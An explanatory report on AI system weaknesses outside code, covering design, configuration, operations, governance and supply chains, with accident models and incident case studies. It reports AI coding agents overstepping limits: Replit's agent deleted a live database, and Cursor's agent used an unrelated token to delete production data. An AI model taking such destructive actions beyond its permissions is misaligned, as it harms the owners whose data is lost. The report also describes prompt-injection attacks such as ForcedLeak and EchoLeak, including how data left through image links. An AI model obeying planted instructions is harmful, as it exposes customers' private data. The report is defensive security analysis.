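# Vulnerabilities in AI systems beyond code: weaknesses in design, configuration, operation, governance and dependencies

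## What counts as a vulnerability when the code works as written?

Vulnerabilities beyond code are weaknesses in an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would remain even if programmers fixed every bug in its code. They lie in the system's design, its settings, its daily operation, the way managers divide authority over it, and the data, software and services it takes from suppliers. Attackers can use them to steal data or take control of a system, and some cause damage without an attacker. Computer security specialists recognised such weaknesses long before companies began letting AI models act on their own.

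### An invented case

A furniture retailer puts an AI agent on its website to answer customers. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands, sending messages or changing files. This one can read customers' messages, look up orders and send e-mail. To save time, the retailer connects it to the order database through its staff's account, so the agent can open any customer's record. An engineer turned off a setting that restricts e-mail to the address on the customer's file because it interfered with a trial, and nobody turned it back on. The retailer rents the language model behind the agent from another company.

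One Saturday a stranger types an instruction into the delivery notes of an order, to collect the names and addresses of recent customers and email them to an outside account. The agent reads the notes while handling the order and follows the instruction. The lookup function returns the records that the agent requests, and the mail function delivers the message as written. A monitoring program sends an alert about the number of lookups to a mailbox that no one reads at weekends. On Monday the support manager wants to switch the agent off but finds that the company has never decided whether she may, and the agent keeps running until Tuesday.

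A programmer who checked the retailer's code would find nothing to correct. The agent acted on the delivery notes because a language model takes in its owner's instructions and everyone else's text as one stream of words. Prompt injection means placing instructions in that stream to redirect the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, explains that developers try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers manipulates into using them.

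In 2025, the security firm Noma Security found a similar problem in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product that lets companies run AI agents over their customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Noma showed that an outsider could put instructions into a web form for sales enquiries, which Salesforce's system stored as customer data. When an employee later queried the agent, it processed the hidden instructions along with the employee's request. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that data could leave because Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses still contained an expired domain. Salesforce learned of the problem on 28 July and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September. It also re-secured the expired domain.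 These measures limit where data can go but don't change how the model processes text from a form.

### Weakness, vulnerability, threat, incident and harm

Weakness is the broadest of the terms, covering any condition in a system, or in how people build, run or manage it, that could contribute to harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, which collects definitions from government publications, defines *weakness* as broadly as a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior" and as narrowly as "poor coding practices". The retailer's unread mailbox is a weakness only in the broad sense.

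A vulnerability is a weakness that, in a particular system, someone can exploit or an accident or ordinary use can trigger. An agent that can open every customer's record has the same weakness wherever it runs, but hardly anyone can exploit it if only three trusted clerks can send the agent messages and the agent cannot send anything out. If the same agent runs on a retailer's website, any stranger can exploit it.

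The US government's definition of a vulnerability is wide enough to cover the retailer's case. The most common version in NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines it as a weakness in "an information system, system security procedures, internal controls, or implementation" that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Security procedures are the rules that staff follow. Internal controls are an organisation's checks on itself, such as a second signature on large payments. Coding errors fall under implementation, which is listed separately. NIST traces much of this wording to CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015), which sets minimum standards for government departments. The 2022 edition also includes a Department of Homeland Security definition that lists design, location, security posture and operation.

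NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* identifies vulnerabilities in governance structures, for example when parts of an agency communicate poorly or set inconsistent priorities. It also lists poorly defined working processes, architectures that lack diversity or resilience, and dependence on particular supply chains or telecommunications providers. The guide was not written with AI agents in mind, but its examples apply to them with little adjustment.

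Some definitions are narrower. One in NIST's glossary limits the word to an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" and mentions CVE, the public list of specific vulnerabilities in products. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reporting, starts more broadly on its *Vulnerability* page, with any set of conditions that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The causes it lists include configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. In practice, CERT/CC concentrates on features of software and hardware that give an attacker abilities they would not otherwise have.

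The implicit policy for an AI system is often hard to define. The retailer never wrote that its agent must not send customers' addresses to strangers, but nobody would dispute that rule. Other cases are less clear. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of security practitioners, AI researchers, lawyers and officials. It adopts CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability but still describes "deep uncertainty" about what counts as one in an AI system. One of its examples is a person in sunglasses, whom a face-recognition system finds harder to identify. The person may be trying to evade the system or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun. A similar dispute affects companies' schemes for accepting reports of flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on such reports,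 takes its title from the view that some misuse is inherent in a product's features.

A threat is a circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, such as by disclosing, altering or destroying information or making a service unavailable. NIST's risk guide distinguishes the threat event from the threat source behind it. In the invented case, the stranger is the threat source and the planted note begins the threat event.

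An incident is an event in which someone exploited a vulnerability or something triggered it, whether or not serious harm followed. NIST's entry for *security incident* is similarly broad and includes occurrences that "actually or potentially" jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts reports of alleged harms and near-harms, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

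Harm is the damage done to people, organisations or the public. Krawczyk and colleagues also describe a stricter test for AI harm from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It requires someone who suffered the harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the event. The retailer's leak meets all four conditions. If the e-mail had bounced, the retailer would still have had an incident, but without that harm.

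### The parts of an AI system

Musser and colleagues distinguish an AI model, which consists only of the numbers that training produces, from an AI system, which also includes the surrounding software, sensors, rules and hardware. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, argued that the vulnerability is in the system, not the model. The participant therefore objected to giving model developers the main responsibility for security, while acknowledging that most other experts did so.

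Training data are the texts, images or records a developer uses to produce a model. Training produces numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has a working copy of the model. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the operator gives the model before any user interacts with it. The retailer, for example, might instruct its model to answer politely and discuss only orders.

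Tools are the programs that the model can call, such as the order lookup and the mail function. Permissions set what those tools may read or change. To use the tools, an agent usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also list outside data sources, memory and planning routines as parts of an agent. They warn that each component gives attackers another place to attack.

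Many organisations never hold the weights of the model they depend on. Instead, an inference provider, a company that runs models for other companies, runs the model on its own machines, so the retailer's customer messages pass through a business its customers have never heard of. Evaluation means testing a model or a whole system, before release and afterwards. Human oversight covers the people who watch the system, approve its riskier actions and can stop it. Both consist largely of people and routines, so inspecting the software can miss their failures entirely.

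### Five families and a sorting test

In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), Pispa and Halunen reviewed existing schemes for classifying AI vulnerabilities, found none that was widely accepted, and proposed their own. Their scheme sorts vulnerabilities by the stage of the system's life, the quality of the system that is harmed, and the effect of an attack. They left out accountability because, they argued, any technical vulnerability already reduces the owner's assurance that the system works properly. The retailer's confusion over who may switch off the agent would have no obvious place in their scheme.

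Weaknesses can also be grouped into families by what would have to change to remove them. That may be the architecture, a setting, a working practice, a decision or allocation of authority, or something the organisation obtains from outside.

| Family | Definition | Sub-types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Removing the weakness takes a change to the architecture: the system's parts and what each can reach | Instructions and outside text in one stream; more autonomy than the task needs; no barriers between agents; no way to stop or undo an action | An agent that reads strangers' messages can also send out customer records |
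| Configuration | Removing it takes a change to a setting; the architecture already allows a safe one | Default or shared passwords; over-broad permissions; open network access; disabled filters or logs | A test machine remains reachable from the internet |
| Operation | Removing it takes a change in how people train, update, run or watch the system | Unread alerts; late software updates; changes without testing; unapproved AI tools at work (shadow AI) | Staff dismiss a genuine warning after hundreds of false ones |
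| Governance | Removing it takes a decision by managers, or a new allocation of authority | No accountable unit; no authority to stop a run; deadlines that override checks; no purchasing rules for AI | Engineers see a test going wrong and have no power to end it |
| Dependency | Removing it takes a change to something from outside, or to the terms of supply | Flawed third-party software; tampered data or models; suppliers with too much access; reliance on one provider | A breach at an AI vendor exposes its clients |

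*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) lists ten causes of failure in government bodies, including several of the sub-types. One is a "governance vacuum", in which IT, security, legal and purchasing departments each have a formal mandate, but none of the mandates covers employees' use of AI tools, and no unit is accountable after an incident. The paper attributes this gap to mandates that predate AI, not to negligence. Its list comes from a literature review, and it leaves interviews and case studies to a later stage of the research.

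Some of the weaknesses in the retailer's case are easy to classify. The agent reads strangers' text and can also fetch and send records. This combination is a design weakness, because separating those functions means rebuilding the agent. Restricting e-mail takes only a click, so the lack of a restriction is a configuration weakness. The manager's uncertain authority is a governance weakness, which a memo could settle.

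The retailer has to change the agent around the model, because a model from another supplier would also read instructions and customer text as one stream. The weakness is therefore not a dependency weakness, even though the retailer rents the model. It would be one if the supplier had delivered a model that someone had tampered with, because replacing the model would then fix the problem.

Under this test, the weakness in the staff database account is one of configuration if the database lets an administrator limit the account to one order at a time. If the database offers only full access or none, the weakness is one of design, because someone has to build a narrower lookup. The database administrator can confirm which case applies.

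No such question is enough to classify the unread mailbox. If weekend staff are present but do not check it, a new routine would fix the problem, so the weakness is operational. If managers declined to pay for weekend cover, the support team cannot fix the problem by working differently, so the weakness is also one of governance. When the fix requires both a new routine and paid weekend cover, it is more accurate to record two weaknesses than to choose one. Salesforce's expired domain also involves two weaknesses. The expired entry is a configuration weakness, which deleting the entry corrects. The lack of review is an operational weakness, because other domains on the list will eventually expire unnoticed unless someone is assigned to review it.

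The cyber agencies use a different five-way division of risks: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Under design and configuration, they describe an agent that sorts customer-support tickets. Its owner adds another company's scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The sorting test divides this scenario among several families. The component is a dependency, the broad access is a setting, the reliance on old authorisations and the weak separation between agents are design weaknesses, and the skipped review is a working practice. The agencies' categories suit assessing what an agent might do. Sorting by remedy is more useful for deciding who must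 act, although the owner must first know enough about the system to say what would fix it.

### Attackers, accidents and ordinary use

The stranger with the delivery note is an attacker, but the retailer's agent could have leaked data without one. A clerk might accidentally swap two digits of an order number, causing the agent to email one customer's address to another. Ordinary use can also trigger the vulnerability. For example, a customer who has taken in a parcel for her neighbour might ask for his telephone number, and the agent might look it up and give it to her. Her request is reasonable, no component has failed, and the agent has done what the retailer built it to do.

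US government definitions explicitly cover accidents as well as attacks. NIST's entry for *threat source* says it can be a person's intent to exploit a vulnerability or a situation that "may accidentally trigger" one. NIST's risk guide gives the example of a server outage, where the same outage can result from an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

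Problems that arise in ordinary use are harder to class as vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's working definition requires an attacker, and some specialists would call the neighbour's telephone number a privacy problem or a poor product. This narrower view excludes many of the problems AI agents can cause. The cyber agencies describe an agent with the goal of keeping a system running as much as possible, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, Salahuddin and colleagues write that when officials accept an AI system's output without scrutiny, mistakes over eligibility for benefits can follow "even when the AI performs within design parameters". Neither example is a documented case, but both follow from properties that agents and their users plainly have.

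What triggers an incident affects how likely it is. Under NIST's guide, assessors estimate the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, and the likelihood of other events from past records and data. A mistake that occurs once in ten thousand conversations may be rare at a small shop but happen daily at a large one. Its rarity in normal traffic offers little protection against an attacker who learns of the weakness, because the attacker can look for it deliberately.

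The same remedy may still work for all three triggers. If the agent had to check who the customer was and could then open only that customer's order, the planted note, the swapped digits and the neighbour's question would not reveal another person's details.

### When a coding flaw enters the subject

An unknown programming error in an organisation's own software is an ordinary bug and falls outside the five families. This report covers a programming error only when the way people handled it, or the fact that it came from outside the organisation, helps explain the harm.

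Vulnerabilities of this kind most often arise when a fix exists but the system's owner delays installing it. The remaining weakness is then in operation, and sometimes in the decision behind the delay. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing an update in a factory often means halting a production line, so operators postpone it or skip it. The paper also describes industrial control systems that engineers designed for isolated sites, without encryption or strong authentication, and that owners later connected to wider networks. Those connections can make a system unsafe even if its code hasn't changed.

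AI systems can also inherit flaws from software that other people wrote. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) maps 48 open-source projects that together make up a typical AI system's software. They rely directly on 4,664 other software components and indirectly on 11,508, with 392 million lines of code in all, more than any ordinary buyer can read. An error in one of these components is a coding flaw for whoever wrote it, but a dependency weakness for everyone downstream, who must find out that they use the component and then obtain a corrected version.

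A flaw can also fall within this report's subject because of a management decision. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures about AI, quotes a company's statement that its efforts to launch features quickly "have introduced additional risks and vulnerabilities that are not fully mitigated". The statement does not separate coding errors from other weaknesses, and companies write such warnings partly for legal protection. But it does record a decision to release products with known risks unresolved. Better programming might have prevented some of those risks, but a different release decision would also have kept them from customers.

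A flaw in the model itself may have no correction to install. Musser and colleagues noted in 2023 that removing a vulnerability from a model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may be impossible. They expected developers and deployers to leave more systems online with known vulnerabilities and to rely on limiting the damage. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and what the system may access.

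## How does a weak procedure turn into harm?

A company that accepts a weakness usually sees no harm at first. The harm comes when something else also goes wrong, which may take years. Researchers worked out how this happens by studying aircraft and nuclear and chemical plants, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI systems.

### Latent conditions and active failures

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) argued that people contribute to disasters in two ways. Front-line staff commit active failures, which are errors or rule violations with an immediate effect. Designers, managers and maintenance staff create latent failures, which can lie dormant until a local event triggers them. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens in the body that cause illness only when combined with stress or a toxin.

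Reason drew on a review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which identified 387 root causes of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. People caused at least 92% of them, but Reason estimated that plant operators initiated only about 8%. Most of the others began in maintenance or in managers' decisions.

A decade later, *Human error* (Reason, 2000) used the term "latent conditions" instead, and noted that the decisions behind them need not be mistakes. Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. One hole rarely causes harm, because an accident happens only when holes in many slices line up. Active failures open holes briefly, while latent conditions can keep them open for years. Latent conditions also provoke active failures, for example by leaving a team short of staff.

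In the invented furniture retailer's case, the disabled e-mail setting and the unread mailbox are latent conditions. An attacker supplied the trigger, so no employee had to make a mistake on the day of the attack.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its order-routing software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to choices that Knight had made up to nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

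The software divided each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg did this while counting the shares traded, and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone had switched it on after that, it would have kept sending orders indefinitely.

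In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg, old code that Knight meant to delete. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. When the programme opened, the seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

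Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading went wrong, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. The engineers had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

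The missed server and the mistaken removal were active failures. The abandoned code, the untested change and the lack of a rule on double-checking were latent conditions. By 2012, Power Peg contained a fault that was harmless as long as nobody ran the function.

### How people get used to warnings

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

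The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The term describes how people depart from a standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) lists warnings that NASA handled inadequately before that launch. On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the seals in the booster rockets' joints and eroded them. Engineers had also raised concerns about how the seals behaved in cold weather. People can read a shuttle's safe return with damaged seals as evidence of danger or as evidence that the damage is tolerable.

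Leveson describes a similar decline at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, before the disastrous leak of 1984. Under pressure to cut costs, the company and its Indian subsidiary stopped refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. No single decision made the plant dangerous. A similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic.

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom Leveson cites, concluded that major accidents often reflect a steady drift towards the limits of safe behaviour under commercial pressure. In a simple reading of the Swiss cheese model, by contrast, the holes in different layers of defence line up by bad luck. If one budget cut weakens several layers at once, their holes are more likely to line up.

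### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson objected to older models mainly because they explained accidents as chains of failures. She describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. Its programmers had instructions that, after any fault, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls unchanged. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after catalyst had entered the reactor and the computer had begun to increase the cooling. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

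Leveson's alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe while it respects certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure, and an accident occurs when nothing adequately enforces them. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the basic unit as a loop in which a controller, either a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, which is its stored picture of the process's current state. If the feedback is missing, late or wrong, the model becomes inaccurate, and a command that is reasonable according to the model can be dangerous.

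John Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft descending to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, a sensor registers the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer turns off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air.

People's mental models can go out of date in the same way. At Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, a reactor exploded in 2014 during a restart. Operators and designers believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

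Managers are also controllers, and Leveson adds responsibility, authority and accountability to their control loops. The retailer's support manager was responsible for the agent, but the company had not decided whether she had the authority to switch it off.

### An analysis of the retailer's agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies STAMP before an accident. The retailer could have worked through STPA's four steps before putting its agent on the website.

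1. **Define the purpose.** The loss to prevent is that a customer's details reach someone with no right to them. The hazard, a state of the system that can lead to this loss, is that the agent can send details to an unconfirmed recipient. The resulting constraint is that details may go only to the address on that customer's file.
2. **Model the control structure.** Senior managers decide what the support manager may do. She can change the agent's settings or switch it off, and the agent sends commands to the order lookup and the mail function. Feedback runs the other way: records return to the agent, alerts go to the support mailbox, and the support manager reports to senior managers.
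3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and ask how it could create the hazard, as the table below does for two of them.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Analysts then ask why a controller would act in that way.

| How a command can be unsafe | The agent sends an e-mail | The manager switches the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | No privacy hazard | She leaves the agent running while it sends out records |
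| It comes when it should not | The agent sends one customer's details to another address | No privacy hazard, though customers lose the service |
| It comes at the wrong time | The agent sends details before anyone has confirmed who is asking | She acts on Tuesday, three days after the planted note |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps sending while the note remains in the order | She restarts the agent before anyone removes the note |

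The agent might send details to the wrong address because nothing in its input reliably separates the owner's instructions from a stranger's note. A check on the recipient's address, outside the model, would stop the message whatever the model produced. The manager might leave the agent running because the alert never reached her, because it gave only a number of lookups, which a busy Saturday could also explain, or because she doubted that she had the authority to stop it. Each of these causes needs a different remedy, and a search for broken components would find none of these problems.

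STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, and analysts can miss scenarios. It also becomes harder to apply as an agent can take more kinds of actions. Analysts have two tools to examine for the retailer's agent, whereas an agent that can run any command on a computer has an almost unlimited number of possible actions.

Evidence on how well STPA performs is limited. Leveson, who developed the method, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and considers the best to be one by Jamal and colleagues (2022) at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant began operating, one expert team applied HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow. After an incident there, a second team applied STPA to the same system without knowing what had happened. Both methods identified physical failures such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team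 recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The comparison covered a single plant, and its results may not carry over to language models.

### Finding causes after an AI agent goes wrong

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from fields such as aviation to incidents involving agents. They separate three groups of causes:

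- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, an unavailable or over-powerful tool, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

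Cognitive errors come closest to the incident, but system and contextual factors produce them. Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. A system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the disclosure. A contextual factor was the presence of the malicious e-mail in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or may have identified them and followed them anyway.

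To decide between these explanations, investigators would need the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences. Public incident databases rarely contain this material. Even the written reasoning may be misleading, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

Activity logs may also expire too soon. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The decisive change at Knight was made seven years before it caused harm, so investigators also need long-lasting records of who changed a system and why. The framework recommends such change logs but has no separate category for management, unlike the aviation scheme it cites, which has levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision.

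### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Suppose the retailer protects its agent with a filter on incoming text, a check on outgoing addresses and an alert that lets staff block a message. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that one says nothing about the others, all three fail together with a probability of

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Now suppose all three run on one server, and on one occasion in 50 a fault there disables them together. This is a common-cause failure. On the other 49 occasions the safeguards fail independently as before, so the combined probability is

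1/50 + (49/50 × 1/1,000) = 0.02098,

or about one in 48. The shared server makes total failure about 21 times as likely.

Adding a fourth safeguard to the same server, again with a one-in-ten failure rate, lowers the chance that every safeguard fails only to about one in 50. Halving the rate of the shared fault instead lowers it to about one in 91. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared cause is much more common than separate failures happening together. Shared causes need not be technical, since the same deadline can shorten the testing of every layer.

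Extra layers can also introduce faults. Leveson cites an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to protect against errors. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

Repetition raises the risk further. If the safeguards fail with probability p each time they are needed, the chance that they hold on all n occasions is (1−p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1−(1−p)ⁿ.

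| Occasions | Independent safeguards (p = 0.001) | With the shared cause (p = 0.02098) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 19.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that each occasion is independent of the others, but latent conditions often violate this assumption. If one deployment in 50 has the shared fault throughout, the chance of at least one failure in 100 occasions is about 11%, not 88%. Fewer deployments suffer a failure, but in those with the fault, the safeguards fail every time. A long record without incidents at other companies would then be weak evidence about the risk at a company that has the fault.

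### Can hindsight blame everything on governance?

In almost every accident, a manager could have spent more, waited longer or asked another question beforehand. An investigator who looks for a governance weakness will therefore nearly always find one, so finding one explains very little about why a particular accident happened.

Leveson argues that the choice of a "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops looking. She lists seven explanations for why a pilot's request for one route led an airliner to turn towards another radio beacon before it crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. They range from pilot error to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and each fully accounts for the same events. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* argues more generally that an accident model's assumptions shape the results of an analysis. Reason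 warned in 1990 that his pathogen metaphor would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident.

One useful test is whether a specific, feasible change would have prevented the event. The investigator has to name the change, identify someone who could have made it with the knowledge available then, and show where it would have stopped the sequence of events. "Better risk culture" fails this test because it is not a specific change.

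The case that a second check could have prevented Knight's losses is fairly strong. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring one could have identified the missed server and averted the losses. Such a procedure was plainly feasible, since other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code. The case for acting on the 97 e-mails is weaker, because staff would have had at most an hour and a half to notice them, work out what an obsolete function's name meant and find the server.

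A finding of weakness is stronger when it rests on evidence from before the event. Engineers had voiced concerns about Challenger's seals before the launch, so identifying that weakness did not depend on hindsight. Such evidence still doesn't show how many equally serious warnings were not followed by an accident. A check that looks easy in hindsight was, before the accident, one of many proposals competing for the same staff.

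The test also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. A second technician might have missed the same server. Several changes might each have prevented the loss, so an investigator cannot simply divide the damage among them. Rasmussen also argued that if a safeguard had removed one trigger, another would probably have set off the accident later. Checking the eighth server would have prevented the events of 1 August, but Knight's router would still have lacked an adequate control on erroneous orders.

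Investigators can sometimes test a proposed change to an AI agent directly, such as adding an address check, by running the agent many times on the same inputs with and without the change and counting how often data gets out. Ezell and colleagues explain that this requires the original model version, its settings and sometimes access to the developer's private systems. It also works best for technical changes. Rerunning the agent can't establish whether the retailer's support manager would have switched it off on Saturday if they had had written authority and a working alert.

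## Which weaknesses are built in by design?

Four design weaknesses recur in incidents with AI agents: permissions broader than the task requires, a single channel for both instructions and outside text, reliance on a single safeguard, and actions that nobody can stop or undo.

### More permission than the task needs

The principle of least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program should get only the access its task requires. Breaking this rule is riskier with an agent than with ordinary software. A conventional program uses only the permissions its code calls for, but an agent works out its actions as it goes and may use any access it has to get past an obstacle.

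Replit sells a service in which an agent builds software from customers' descriptions. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, had been building for nine days. According to SaaStr, the deletion removed 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It happened after some database queries had returned nothing. At the time, Replit's apps used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by NDTV and said the company was separating the two databases.

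On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did similar damage at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the event a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when a credential did not match. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete data.

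Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token has unlimited powers. Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. If Railway is right, part of the weakness was in configuration. But apart from a scheme for third-party apps, the narrower tokens restrict where the holder can act, not which operations they can perform. A token created to change domains in the live environment could apparently still have deleted the data there, and only Railway could build one limited to changing domains.

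### Instructions and outside text in one channel

The invented retailer's agent followed instructions in a stranger's delivery note because the note reached the model in the same stream as the retailer's instructions. The model only uses that stream to predict the "next token" (a word or piece of a word), as the NCSC puts it in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

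Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. The Record reports that the NCSC thinks language models may never have an equivalent fix.

Filters that look for planted instructions catch many of them. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, is unimpressed by products that advertise a 95% detection rate (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). If an attacker sends 50 differently worded messages and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and it would be higher for an attacker who learns from each failure.

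Willison therefore advises people to look at what an agent can do once an attack gets through. Data theft becomes easy when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because there is then nothing to steal, no way for an outsider to plant an instruction, or no way for the data to leave. The rule covers only theft, and an agent that reads untrusted content and can delete files is dangerous even if it cannot send data out.

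In practice the third element is hard to remove, as EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows. Copilot could not send email, but it could read an employee's messages and files, including mail from outsiders, and the employee's software displayed its answers. That software automatically loaded images from web addresses in the answers, and such an address can carry data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defences that Microsoft had in place: a detector for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of sites that the software could contact. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security got past all three.

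Aim's researchers reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Nobody has found evidence that an attacker used it against a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows that such a theft was possible, but not how often such thefts occur.

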